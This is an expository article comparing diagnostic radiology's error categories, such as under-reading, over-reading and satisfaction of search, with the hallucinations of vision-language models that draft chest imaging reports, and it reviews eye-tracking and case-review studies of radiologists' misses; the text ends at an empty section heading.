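# Classifying the errors of vision-language models with the error categories of diagnostic radiology

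## Reading errors and hallucinations: the basic concepts

In diagnostic radiology, physicians examine X-rays, CT scans and other images of the inside of the body and write a report on each examination. The report is usually the only communication the doctor who requested the examination receives from the radiologist, so a mistake in it can directly affect the patient's treatment. Mistakes are common. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites an error rate of 3 to 5 percent in everyday work and about 30 percent when researchers review old examinations. Radiologists have studied these mistakes since the 1940s and sorted them into categories, such as missed findings and harmless shadows reported as disease.

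Vision-language models now do some of the same work as radiologists. They take images and text as input and write text, such as a draft report on a chest film or an answer to a question about it. Researchers call many of the models' mistakes hallucinations but do not agree on what the term covers. Radiology's older error categories might describe these mistakes better, but they might also rest on assumptions about human eyes and attention that do not hold for a computer program. Judging whether the categories fit requires knowing how radiologists and models each get from an image to a written description.

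### The steps of a reading

*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors by the step at which they occur, from data collection, through the detection and characterization of findings, to the communication of the result. Errors can arise during data collection, before anyone looks at the image, because the radiologist may lack the patient's history or earlier scans. In one case, a melanoma patient had undergone spinal surgery through the breastbone, and the radiologist, who did not know of the operation, mistook the defect in the bone for a metastasis.

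The next step is detection, and eye tracking has been used to divide its failures into three kinds. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded where clinicians looked while they searched chest films for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe the three kinds of miss. In a search error (about 30 percent of misses), the eyes never land on the nodule. In a recognition error (about 25 percent), they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error (about 45 percent), they stay on it or keep coming back, but the clinician still does not report it. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, explain that a gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule counted as a look, and that 600 milliseconds separated a recognition error from a decision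 error.

That time limit is a weak point because different abnormalities take different times to recognize, so using one cut-off for all of them can put a miss in the wrong class, as *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* argues. But this objection doesn't affect the search errors, so the finding that clinicians had looked directly at most of the nodules they missed still stands. Wu and Wolfe describe a later experiment that also showed radiologists can look at something and miss it. The experimenters pasted a picture of a gorilla into a stack of chest CT slices, and 20 of 24 radiologists who were searching for nodules failed to notice it, although their eyes rested on it for a third of a second on average.

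Once the reader has noticed something, the next job is to say what it means. Iannessi and colleagues describe this step with Bayes' rule:

p(H | D) ∝ p(D | H) × p(H)

Here H is a hypothesis such as "this patient has cancer" and D is what the image shows. The plausibility of H depends on how well it would explain the image and on p(H), its probability before imaging. A patch in the lung of a coughing patient with known cancer may be a metastasis or an inflammation, and the image alone may not show which. Errors of interpretation include over-calling, in which the reader reports a real but harmless feature as disease. After interpreting the image, the radiologist still has to write the report, and a correct finding may not help the patient if the sentence describing it is unclear.

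In everyday use, radiologists reduce these categories to two. In a perceptual error, the reader did not see the abnormality; in an interpretive (or cognitive) error, the reader saw it but misjudged what it meant. Brady puts the perceptual share at 60 to 80 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the eye-tracking result. A radiologist who stares at a nodule, dismisses it and writes nothing leaves the same report as one who never looked there, and a reviewer who has only the report and the film will probably call both errors perceptual.

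### Errors, differences of opinion and the reference standard

Two radiologists can disagree without either having made a mistake. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* notes that even experienced chest specialists may characterize a lung nodule differently. Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. Brady reports a study in which three experienced readers reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans. Their new readings differed in major ways from a colleague's earlier report in 26 percent of cases and from their own in 32 percent.

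A reasonable difference of opinion between two readers is usually called a discrepancy. An interpretation is an error only if it is wrong by some standard outside the two opinions. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (Burti, Zotti and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the literature on human patients, lists tissue samples, surgical findings, laboratory tests and long follow-up among the possible standards. Such a record of what is truly in the image is called the reference standard. Agreement between readers is a poor substitute because both may make the same mistake.

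*Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* describes a clear error. After a man fell two meters, the radiologist on call reported one fracture in a neck vertebra but missed another in the same bone. A second look at the scan revealed it. Many cases are less clear, and knowing the outcome makes them look clearer than they were. In a mammography study that Brady cites, reviewers found signs of cancer on 41 percent of earlier, supposedly clean mammograms when they read them blind, and on 75 percent of the same mammograms when they knew where the cancer later appeared.

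Two numbers, both measured against a reference standard, describe a reader's performance on a given finding. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the finding in which the reader reports it. Specificity is the share of cases without the finding in which the reader does not report it. Suppose 20 of 100 chest films show a collapsed lung, and a reader reports one on 16 of those 20 and on 8 of the other 80. Sensitivity is 16/20, or 80 percent, and specificity is 72/80, or 90 percent. Because some diseased and healthy images look alike, raising one measure tends to lower the other. A reader who reports every faint suspicion misses few findings but raises many false alarms.

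Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone. In *HalluCXR*, a test of six models on chest films, Wang and Li (2026) asked Qwen2-VL, an open model, yes-or-no questions about particular findings. It mostly answered "no", so its specificity was 88.8 percent but its sensitivity was only 20.8 percent.

The reference standard for models is often weak. Many test sets use labels that a program extracts from the radiologist's original report. In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, an audit that led him to withdraw the results of his own earlier test, Kozłowski (2026) points out that a report may omit a visible finding or describe it in uncertain terms. A model that correctly mentions a nodule the radiologist did not report would then be scored as having invented it. Kozłowski therefore stopped using "hallucination" for his measurements and adopted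 the more accurate term "automated report-label discordance".

### How a vision-language model produces a report

Most models of this kind have three parts, and *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating chest X-ray reports, describes them plainly. An image encoder, a neural network that its developers have already trained on images, converts the picture into a sequence of number lists called features. A smaller network, the projector, converts the features into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then takes them in alongside the written instruction and produces the report one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In symbols, the probability of a whole report is a product:

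P(report | image, instruction) = ∏ₜ P(tokenₜ | image, instruction, token₁ … tokenₜ₋₁)

Each new token depends on the image, the instruction and everything the model has already written. The model has no separate step for identifying what the image shows before it generates text.

Visual detail can be lost before it reaches the language model. A CT scan is a stack of many slices and yields many features, so some designs compress them. *Resolution Meets Reduction* (2026) compares projectors that pass on all the features with ones that pass on fewer. If the encoder or the compression loses a small nodule, the language model cannot recover it, but will still write a fluent sentence about that part of the lung.

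The language model also adds content that does not come from the film, because it has learned in training which words tend to follow which. If a draft so far reads "There is a small left pleural", the next word will almost certainly be "effusion" (fluid around the lung), whatever the pixels show, because hardly any other word follows that phrase in radiology reports. A phrase about collapsed lung tissue beside the fluid may well come next, since reports often mention the two together. One weakly supported word early in the sentence is enough to start this, and the result reads exactly like a true finding.

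Wang and Li found that their six models reported common findings on films that did not show them and failed to report rare ones. They interpret this as a bias toward findings that were frequent in training. The evidence is only suggestive, because a reader who sees a faint shadow and guesses the most common explanation would make similar errors. In *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) write that the faults may lie in both the analysis of the image and the generation of the text. They also cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that training on human ratings can make the problem worse, because it penalizes expressions of uncertainty and so favors confident answers.

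Radiologists also rely on expectation, represented by p(H), but theirs is about the patient, and a good radiologist can weigh it against the image. The model's expectation is about text. The two often coincide. Most chest films show no collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a model that writes "no pneumothorax" by default will usually be right. Such an answer is ungrounded, meaning that it does not depend on the visible evidence for the finding, and counting errors will not detect it when it is correct.

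### What counts as a hallucination

The narrow definition covers content that the image does not support. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark of everyday pictures, uses this definition and applies the label to absent things, visible things wrongly described, and claims about things the picture could not show, such as the country of a generic beach. A radiological example of this last error would be "unchanged since the previous examination" from a model that received a single film. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to each phrase, because an answer that is medically plausible as a whole can still contain phrases with no real connection to the image.

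Some authors define hallucination more narrowly. In *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, which covers AI-processed images rather than written reports, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026) use the term only for realistic abnormalities that the software has made up. They use "illusion" for a lesion that the software erases. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* counts invented findings as hallucinations, along with cases where the model mistakes the type of scan or the body region.

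Under the wide definition, any wrong content in a report is a hallucination, and so is the omission of a visible finding. Wang and Li use this definition, as do Salehi and colleagues. *Med-StepBench* (2026) likewise includes both false alarms and misses when it tests whether models identify lesions. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) use both definitions in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*. They define a hallucination as output that the image or the clinical context does not support, but elsewhere list missed findings among the examples.

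A hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. A chest film has a small effusion on the right, a nodule in the upper left lung, and a round nipple shadow low on the right. Nothing else is abnormal. A model drafts four statements about the film.

| Statement in the draft | What the film shows | Invented findings only | Unsupported content | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small right pleural effusion." | The effusion | no | no | no |
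| "Nodule at the right base." | The nipple shadow | no | yes | yes |
| "Fracture of the left sixth rib." | Intact ribs | yes | yes | yes |
| "The left lung is clear." | The left-sided nodule | no | disputable | yes |
| **Hallucinations** | | **1** | **2 or 3** | **3** |

The rib fracture is a fabricated finding, because nothing on the film could be mistaken for one. The nipple shadow is an over-call. The last statement is harder to classify. As a failure to mention the nodule, it is an omission and falls outside the narrow definition, but taken literally, it is a claim that the image contradicts. If the draft had said nothing about the left lung, the count under the narrow definition would indisputably be two.

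The hallucination rate also depends on the unit of counting. The rate for this draft ranges from 25 to 75 percent by statement, depending on the definition, but is 100 percent by report because the draft contains at least one hallucination under every definition. A model that left every draft blank would have a perfect score under the narrow definition but a sensitivity of zero. A clinician can therefore learn little from a published hallucination rate unless the definition and unit are reported with it.

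### Outcome and cause

The overlooked nodule in the constructed draft is an outcome that anyone with the film and a reference standard can establish, but the draft does not reveal its cause. The encoder or projector may have lost the nodule, or the features may have preserved it and the language model may have written the stock phrase anyway. Alternatively, the model may have been asked only about fluid and would have named the nodule if asked for all findings, which is a task-induced omission. A human miss can result from a search, recognition or decision error, and researchers needed eye tracking to distinguish these causes.

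Radiology's error categories mix descriptions of what happened with explanations of why. In the most widely used list, the twelve types that Kim and Mansfield published in 2014, "under-reading" means that a visible abnormality went unreported. "Satisfaction of search" also implies a cause. It refers to a miss that occurs after the reader has found a first abnormality, and the name comes from the theory that the reader was satisfied with that finding and stopped looking. Wu and Wolfe report that later research provides evidence against this theory, and some researchers now prefer "subsequent search miss", which describes only the outcome.

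Research on hallucination is beginning to face the same issue. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) announced a special report in one of its journals that describes the lack of a single definition as a problem and proposes a taxonomy by origin, separating errors caused by unsound reasoning from those caused by irrelevant or misleading inputs. Classifying errors this way requires evidence about how the model produced its answer, or at least experiments that change the image or instruction and record the effect on the answer.

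Radiology's error categories may describe the mistakes of vision-language models without explaining them. Models may miss, over-call and misplace findings much as radiologists do, and counting these errors against a reference standard can show how often. It is harder to find out whether the errors have the same causes, but this matters to the clinician who checks a model's draft. A radiologist who knows that people overlook second findings can make a habit of searching again after the first, but that habit will catch a model's omissions only if the model also tends to overlook second findings.

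## Case reviews of radiologists' errors

### From counting misses to naming causes

Under-reading and over-reading, the oldest of radiology's error categories, came from a test of equipment. In the 1940s the US Veterans Administration had chest films of every soldier on file and wanted to know which type of film was best for finding tuberculosis. Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, recounts how a team of radiologists, lung specialists and a statistician compared the types by how much under-reading (missed disease) and over-reading (false alarms) each led to. The team reported in 1947 that no type of film did better than the others, but that the five readers disagreed with one another far more than expected. That report and a 1949 follow-up by the radiologist Henry Garland together showed that readers contradicted each other in about 30 percent of cases and their own earlier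 readings in about 20 percent.

Garland found nearly the same rates, 30 and 21 percent, in a 1959 study of 5,000 chest films that Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024) summarize in *Let us talk about mistakes*. Experienced radiologists in his studies missed about 30 percent of the films that showed disease and over-read about 2 percent of those that did not. He also pointed out that an error rate depends on the denominator. If a reader misses three of 10 films that show disease and over-reads two of 90 that do not, the error rate is 5 percent across all 100 films, but the reader has missed 30 percent of the films with disease. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same difference in denominators to explain why the everyday error rate is a few percent while retrospective reviews find 30 percent. The everyday rate is based on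 all examinations, and the retrospective rate only on those that show an abnormality.

These numbers don't show why a reader missed something. In 1992 Renfrew and colleagues looked for reasons in 182 cases from a US teaching hospital's problem case conferences, where radiologists review readings that went wrong. Under-reading and faulty reasoning were among the most common categories, and fewer cases were put down to complacency, lack of knowledge or poor communication. Radiology's list of errors has therefore mixed outcomes and causes since at least 1992, since "under-reading" describes a report, while "complacency" and "lack of knowledge" describe the person who wrote it.

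### Kim and Mansfield's twelve types

Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, extended Renfrew's scheme. They worked with 656 examinations from a US Army medical center, dated July 2002 to January 2010, in which radiologists had at first missed or misjudged something and the correct diagnosis came late. Two radiologists reviewed each examination and agreed on the type or types of error. They arrived at 1,269 errors of twelve types. The title of their paper refers to repeated mistakes: in 196 of the 656 cases, according to AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*, a later examination gave radiologists another chance at the diagnosis and they missed it again. (That news item, on an earlier conference presentation, gives the total as 1,279 errors, a difference too small to matter here.)

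The table keeps Kim and Mansfield's numbering. Its definitions draw on Radiopaedia's *Errors in diagnostic radiology* and on Sorantin and colleagues, who also supply the shares of examinations. The shares of errors come from Iannessi and colleagues and, for poor communication, from Brady. For complications, the share of errors is estimated from the share of examinations.

| No. | Type | What happens | % of 1,269 errors | % of 656 examinations |
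|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complacency (over-reading) | The reader notices a feature but gives it the wrong meaning, typically taking something harmless for disease | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Faulty reasoning | The reader recognizes a finding as abnormal but attributes it to the wrong cause | 9 | 17 |
| 3 | Lack of knowledge | The reader sees the finding but does not know enough to interpret it | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | Under-reading | The reader misses a finding that is visible in retrospect | 42 | 82 |
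| 5 | Poor communication | The reader interprets the finding correctly, but the message does not reach the treating doctor | 0.08 | about 0 |
| 6 | Technique | The limits of the examination hide the finding | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | Prior examination | The reader misses the finding after failing to consult earlier images or reports | 5 | 11 |
| 8 | History | The reader misses the finding because the clinical history is incomplete or wrong | 2 | 3 |
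| 9 | Location | The reader misses a finding outside the area of interest, often at the edge of the image | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | Satisfaction of search | The reader finds one abnormality and misses another | 22 | 44 |
| 11 | Complication | A procedure harms the patient | under 1 | 1 |
| 12 | Satisfaction of report | The reader relies too much on an earlier report and repeats its mistake | 6 | 12 |

"Location" errors are a kind of omission, although the name suggests a finding reported on the wrong side of the body or in the wrong organ. The list has no separate type for that mistake. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that confuse left and right, and note that the consequences can be severe, but they treat these as slips of writing and leave them out of their review. The list also has no type for a fabricated finding. Over-reading comes closest, but it starts from something present in the image.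 In one case from *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples*, a woman was coughing blood, and a radiologist mistook a calcified nodule in her lung for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery.

Secondary sources give different percentages for under-reading, the most common type of error, apparently because they divide the same count by different totals. Brady puts it at 42 percent, which would be 533 of 1,269 errors, and Sorantin and colleagues put it at 82 percent, which would be 538 of 656 examinations. Rounding explains the difference between the two counts. The figures for the other types match in the same way. Satisfaction of search, for example, comes to 279 by one calculation and 289 by the other. The shares of examinations add up to 196 percent because reviewers found nearly two errors per examination, and the 0.08 percent for poor communication is a single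 case.

These "errors" are labels, and a single mistake can receive more than one. In Medality's *Research and Classification of Errors*, a recorded lecture, the radiologist Michael Bruno describes one of Kim and Mansfield's cases, a patient with side pain who had a CT scan for suspected kidney stones. The radiologist reported no stones and overlooked a very subtle abnormality in the muscle beside the spine, which turned out to be a rare cancer. This miss counted twice, as an under-reading error and as a location error. Bruno adds that 67 percent of the cases had more than one type of error.

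The figures do not show how many misses the reviewers were unable to explain, because almost any cause of an omission can appear beside the label "under-reading". Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, describe the 42 percent as the share of misses without an identifiable cause, and add another 42 percent for misses with a cause such as satisfaction of search, location or an incomplete history. But the muscle tumor belongs to both groups. The shares of examinations also show that such overlap was common. If 82 percent involved under-reading and 44 percent satisfaction of search, at least 26 percent must have involved both, though some of those examinations may have contained two separate misses.

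### Perceptual and interpretive errors

Many authors reduce the list to perceptual and interpretive errors. Zhang and colleagues give the same perceptual share as Brady, 60 to 80 percent, which leaves 20 to 40 percent for interpretation. Kim and Mansfield's numbers are similar, although the split depends on how one classifies the types in between. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* counts under-reading, location and satisfaction of search as perceptual, and these make up 71 percent of all errors. Over-reading, faulty reasoning and lack of knowledge are interpretive and make up 13 percent. Prior examination, history and satisfaction of report can be either, depending on the case, and make up another 13 percent.

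Zhang and colleagues describe a patient who had undergone radiotherapy for throat cancer. Four MRI scans at different times showed an abnormal signal in his right jawbone. The first two reports did not mention it, and the third called it a metastasis, but radiation had damaged the bone and an infection had set in. Zhang and colleagues classify the omission as a perceptual error and the mistaken metastasis as a cognitive one. The cognitive label is well supported, because the third report shows that the radiologist saw the signal, but the perceptual label is a guess. A radiologist may have noticed the signal earlier, thought it an ordinary effect of the treatment and left it out.

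Waite and colleagues acknowledge that decision errors, in which the reader looked at the lesion and dismissed it, are not strictly perceptual. But hospitals do not track radiologists' eyes during routine work, so in practice researchers call every omission perceptual. If 45 percent of misses were decision errors, as in the eye-tracking experiments on lung nodules, the share of errors in which the reader failed to perceive the abnormality would fall from 60–80 percent to 33–44 percent. This is only an illustration, since nodules on chest films may not be typical of radiology as a whole, but it suggests that "most errors are perceptual" is mainly a statement about omissions. The claim that most errors in these collections are omissions is much better supported.

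### What a sample of delayed diagnoses leaves out

Kim and Mansfield's sample was unlikely to include many cases of over-reading, because it consisted of delayed diagnoses, and a diagnosis can be delayed only if the patient has a disease. A healthy patient whose radiologist mistakes a nipple shadow for a nodule may go through a needless CT scan and weeks of anxiety, but no diagnosis is delayed. Over-reading makes up 1 percent of the errors, or about 13 cases. The true number may be somewhat higher, since Radiopaedia's definition of faulty reasoning also includes over-reading, but even if every case of faulty reasoning were over-reading, the total would be only 10 percent.

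Studies that start from a set of ordinary examinations find far more over-calls. In a *Correction* to their 2023 study of bone and joint radiographs, Huhtanen and colleagues report 67 missed findings and 32 over-calls among 1,006 radiographs, so nearly a third of the errors were over-calls. At Garland's old rates, a reader misses 30 percent of the films that show disease and over-calls 2 percent of the rest. In a set of 1,000 screening films, 50 of which show disease, that reader would make 15 misses and 19 over-calls. Over-calls can outnumber misses even when few healthy patients are over-called, because most people who undergo screening are healthy.

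Lawsuits are a second source of evidence that most errors are omissions, but they have a similar bias. Waite and colleagues cite an analysis of 496 suits, 78 percent of which were brought for failure to diagnose. *Errors in Radiology* (Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues, 2024) reports that under-reading accounted for 66.7 percent of insurance claims. Patients have a strong reason to sue over a cancer that grew untreated, and probably a weaker one to sue over a false alarm that a second scan corrected.

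Bruno notes that Kim and Mansfield did not collect cases very systematically, but added them to the file whenever the radiologists became aware of them. The file therefore omits errors that nobody discovered or that left no usable record. Only nine of the 656 initial misses occurred on ultrasound, compared with 354 on radiographs. These figures do not include how many examinations of each kind the hospital performed, so they cannot show whether ultrasound is safer. Iannessi and colleagues, discussing complaints against radiologists, suggest that ultrasound may appear less often because a second expert cannot reassess it afterwards as easily as a stored CT scan.

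All the errors came from faculty radiologists, which may help explain why lack of knowledge accounts for only 3 percent of them. Zhang and colleagues write that errors of this kind often occur among students and junior physicians.

For these reasons, the percentages describe the makeup of one hospital's file of late diagnoses, not the chance that a radiologist will make a given error on the next film. They are a different kind of number from the percentages of each error type that a vision-language model makes on a fixed set of test images. If a third of the model's errors were over-calls, its errors would look very different from those in Kim and Mansfield's table and quite similar to those in the study by Huhtanen and colleagues.

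### Causes assigned in hindsight

The two reviewers knew that each examination contained an error and knew the correct diagnosis. This makes missed findings look easier to see, as the mammography reviewers showed, and may also make the cause of an error seem obvious. Their agreement offers limited protection against this bias, because both knew the outcome. A consensus label also does not show whether the reviewers initially disagreed.

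Some misses have no explanation. Bruno shows a film of a patient with the history "swallowed coin" on which the coin is plainly visible. A highly skilled pediatric radiologist missed it twice and later could not understand how. The finding was not subtle and the history was not misleading, so the evidence supports no classification more specific than "under-reading".

In other cases, the radiologist who made the error explains it. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* describes a woman who fell down stairs and had pain in both hips. The on-call radiologist read her X-ray and CT as normal and missed a fracture of the right hip. Most fractures appear as dark lines, but here the broken ends had been driven into each other and formed a bright one. When asked about it later, the radiologist said he had not expected a bright line. The review concludes that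 his expectation blinded him to the fracture. That may well be true, but he gave his explanation after learning what he had missed, and he might have sincerely said the same thing if he had never looked closely at that part of the bone.

Another patient in the same review had advanced stomach cancer and a swollen, painful abdomen. The radiologist saw that the lining of the abdominal cavity was thickened, concluded that the cancer had spread there, and overlooked a feeding tube that had slipped out of place and was leaking nutrients into the cavity. The review classifies this error as type 4, under-reading, and attributes it to premature closure, the habit of settling on a diagnosis too early. It could equally be called satisfaction of search, since the radiologist found one abnormality and missed a second. Faulty reasoning also fits, because the radiologist attributed real thickening to the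 wrong cause. All three labels fit the facts, but they suggest different remedies: a closer look at the whole scan for under-reading, a second search after the first finding for satisfaction of search, or a longer list of possible diagnoses for faulty reasoning.

Of the twelve categories, satisfaction of search involves the strongest causal claim, that the radiologist would have found the second abnormality if the first had not been there. Case reviews cannot test this because they do not show how the same radiologist would have read the scan without the first abnormality. Some second abnormalities are hard to see, and radiologists would miss many of them on an otherwise normal scan. The 22 percent in the table is therefore the share of errors in which reviewers saw a reported finding followed by an unreported one. Testing whether the first finding contributed to the miss requires experiments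 in which researchers can add or remove it.

### The DAC framework

Others have tried to organize the errors better. Brook and colleagues separated errors by people from latent faults in the system and from outside causes such as power failures. Iannessi and colleagues sort errors by the steps of a reading. They call their scheme the DAC framework, for data, analysis and communication, and count both detection and characterization as analysis. They chose this approach because they find Kim and Mansfield's types hard to use for preventing errors, think those types do not properly follow the order of cause and effect, and want a scheme that agrees with current theories of decision-making under uncertainty.

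| Stage | Kim and Mansfield's types | % of errors | Examples of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Technique, prior examination, history, location | 16 | Obtain earlier scans; postpone the reading if information is missing |
| Analysis: detection | Under-reading, satisfaction of search, satisfaction of report | 70 | Use a checklist; search again after a first finding |
| Analysis: characterization | Over-reading, faulty reasoning, lack of knowledge | 13 | Reconsider the first interpretation; keep knowledge up to date |
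| Communication | Poor communication | about 0 | Use structured reports; state uncertainty |

Classifying errors by stage is useful mainly because each stage has its own precautions. Iannessi and colleagues argue that data errors, though less common than errors of analysis, may be easier to prevent, because a radiologist can call a colleague or ask the patient about past operations. They expect less from teaching radiologists about cognitive biases, because research has shown that awareness alone often fails to reduce them.

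They also think that Kim and Mansfield's one case of poor communication understates the problem, and they describe a patient whose radiologist correctly reported a suspected brain metastasis from breast cancer. The surgeon received the report but assumed that the cancer team already knew. A year later the patient returned for the same examination, and the metastasis had grown. A review limited to misread images would miss this case.

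The framework leaves some of the old difficulties in place. It classes location errors as data errors, meaning failures to collect information, although a lesion at the edge of a scan is in the data and the radiologist has failed to notice it. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* more plausibly treats these errors as perceptual. The framework also keeps the name "satisfaction of search" and the presumed cause, a drop in attention after the first discovery. Its percentages are Kim and Mansfield's, regrouped, so over-calling is as rare as before. Iannessi and colleagues themselves call the framework over-simplified. It also doesn't help classify an unexplained omission, which may be a failure of either detection or characterization.

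## Experiments on satisfaction of search in human readers

### Berbaum's paired design

In the 1960s, the radiologists Tuddenham and Smith proposed the theory that readers stop looking because they are satisfied with a first find. Tuddenham's remedy was to teach radiologists to scan every film in a fixed pattern, such as left to right. Nobody tested the explanation for about 30 years, according to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*.

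A test of satisfaction of search has to rule out that readers missed the second lesion simply because it was hard to see. *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) did this by comparing two versions of each chest film. Both versions showed the same real ("native") lesion, and one also had a simulated lung nodule well away from it. Radiologists read both versions, and the experimenters scored only the reports about the native lesion. Because that lesion looked exactly the same in both versions, any difference between the two scores had to come from the nodule.

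Berbaum and colleagues measured accuracy with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as a reader's threshold for reporting moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve measures how well readers distinguish films with a lesion from films without one, regardless of how readily they report lesions. On average, this area was smaller when the nodule was present (p = 0.025). Pooling all the readers' responses into one curve gave a weaker result (p = 0.08).

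### Whether readers stop early

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten readers in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* and found that total reading time was the same for films with two lesions, one or none. If satisfied readers stopped searching, they should have finished sooner on films with two lesions, if only because they had two chances of an early find. A typical reading lasted 46 seconds, with the nodule found after 18 seconds and the native lesion after 25. The nodule again lowered accuracy.

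Eye tracking also gave evidence against early stopping. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998), 20 radiologists read ten films with and without a nodule. They looked at the native lesions they missed for 7.8 seconds when the nodule was there and 7.5 seconds when it was not. Readers who had stopped searching early would probably not have looked at the lesions for so long. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000), 20 readers said aloud what they were looking at and what they suspected. Most of the remaining misses seemed to be failures to recognize the lesion, since it was rare for readers to mention a lesion and then dismiss it. But talking reduced the satisfaction of search effect, perhaps because it made readers search more carefully, so these misses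 may not be typical.

The timing evidence is limited because total reading time includes the seconds a reader spends examining and reporting the nodule, which can hide a shorter search elsewhere. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later chest CT experiment by Berbaum's group that measured the two separately. Its readers, mostly trainees, spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the added nodule and 12 seconds less on the others, so their total time hardly changed even though they cut short their search of the rest of the scan. A 1995 chest-film experiment by Samuel and colleagues also found shorter readings when there were two lesions, but it gave readers only 30 seconds per film, and they ran out of time on more than 80 percent of the films.

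### Seeing less or reporting less

*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the paired design with 20 radiologists, who read 64 digital chest images with and without an added nodule. The nodule made no difference to their accuracy as measured by the ROC curve (p = 0.93), or to their reading time, but it made them more reluctant to report anything else. Averaged over strict and lenient thresholds, they reported the native lesion on about 29 percent of the images that had one with the nodule present, down from 35 percent without it, and their false alarm rate fell from about 12 to 8 percent.

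These radiologists missed more lesions but were no worse at telling diseased from healthy images. An experimenter who counted only misses would have attributed the result to faulty perception. Researchers now call a drop in correct reports alone a Type I effect, and a drop in both correct reports and false alarms a Type II effect. Berbaum and colleagues reanalyzed the early film studies and found signs of both. *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017) repeated the experiment with 20 radiologists near the end of their working day and again found a Type II effect. Nobody knows why the effect changed between the film and digital studies, though Berbaum and colleagues suspect changes in training and practice.

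Pointing out the nodule does not reduce satisfaction of search either. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell gave readers computer prompts that marked the nodule. The effect was about as large as before, even when the prompts marked nothing else.

### A mind set on more of the same, or depleted attention

The perceptual-set theory says that finding one abnormality prepares the reader to find others like it, at the expense of those that look different. This could explain why a reader might look straight at a second lesion and still miss it. The best support comes from a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 kinds of target. People who had found one target missed fewer second targets when the two shared a color or category, and fewest when they were identical, such as two pistols. But they still missed some identical targets,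 so a lack of similarity cannot explain every miss. Among patients with several injuries, satisfaction of search was weaker when both fractures were minor than when one was major. This fits the theory only loosely, because two minor fractures need not look alike.

According to the resource-depletion theory, the first find takes up attention and working memory, leaving less for the rest of the search. Most of the evidence comes from students looking for the letter T among shapes resembling an L. When a T disappeared as soon as they had found it, they missed fewer of the remaining ones. They were especially likely to miss a second T if their eyes reached it 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, an interval in which people are poor at recognizing a new target. Clutter around a T made it harder to find when it was the second target, but not when it was the only one. Nobody had tested this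 theory directly on radiologists by the time of the 2021 review. A lapse of half a second also seems a poor explanation for missing a lesion that the reader looked at for nearly 8 seconds.

The review combines the theories by proposing that the target just found becomes a template, a mental picture of what to look for. Holding the template in memory would use up attention and favor similar targets, but these effects would fade with time. This would also explain why people who search longer after finding a first target miss fewer second targets. The proposal is largely untested, though, and the longer searchers may just have had more chances to find the second target.

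### Selection bias

Many of the letter experiments, unlike Berbaum's, include only the trials in which the person found the obvious target first. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that this restriction can create an effect where there is none, although it seems reasonable because the theories are about what happens after a find.

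Their example can be worked through with 1,000 images, each containing a faint target and an obvious one. Suppose people find the faint target 65 percent of the time and the obvious one 90 percent of the time, and that finding one doesn't affect finding the other. They then find both in 585 images and only the obvious one in 315. Suppose also that they find the obvious target first in 80 percent of the 585, or 468 images. Among all the images where people found the obvious target first, they went on to find the faint one in 468 out of 468 + 315, or 60 percent. This looks like a loss of 5 percentage points from the 65 percent for a faint target on its own. The whole loss comes from leaving out the 117 images in which people found both targets but found the faint one first.

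Becker and colleagues therefore compare the result with the rate to expect if there were no effect:

expected rate = p × r / (p × r + 1 − p)

Here p is the detection rate for the faint target, and r is the share of trials with both targets found in which readers found the obvious target first. With p = 0.65 and r = 0.8, the expected rate is 60 percent, so the apparent loss disappears. The significant effects in two of their own experiments, which had 59 participants in all, disappeared in the same way.

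Other researchers had tried to remove the bias by comparing each second target with the same target alone in an otherwise identical display. Becker and colleagues object that the layout explains little of the variation, since attention also drifts from one trial to the next. When they reanalyzed a data set collected with this method, the effect was 1.63 standard deviations by the usual calculation, 1.50 with matched displays and 0.95 with their formula.

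Berbaum's design avoids the problem because it counts every native lesion, regardless of the order in which readers find abnormalities. But this also means it cannot show that finding the nodule caused the miss. The nodule's presence alone might cause it, for instance by distracting readers who never recognize it as a nodule.

### Virtual mammograms and ghosts in the forest

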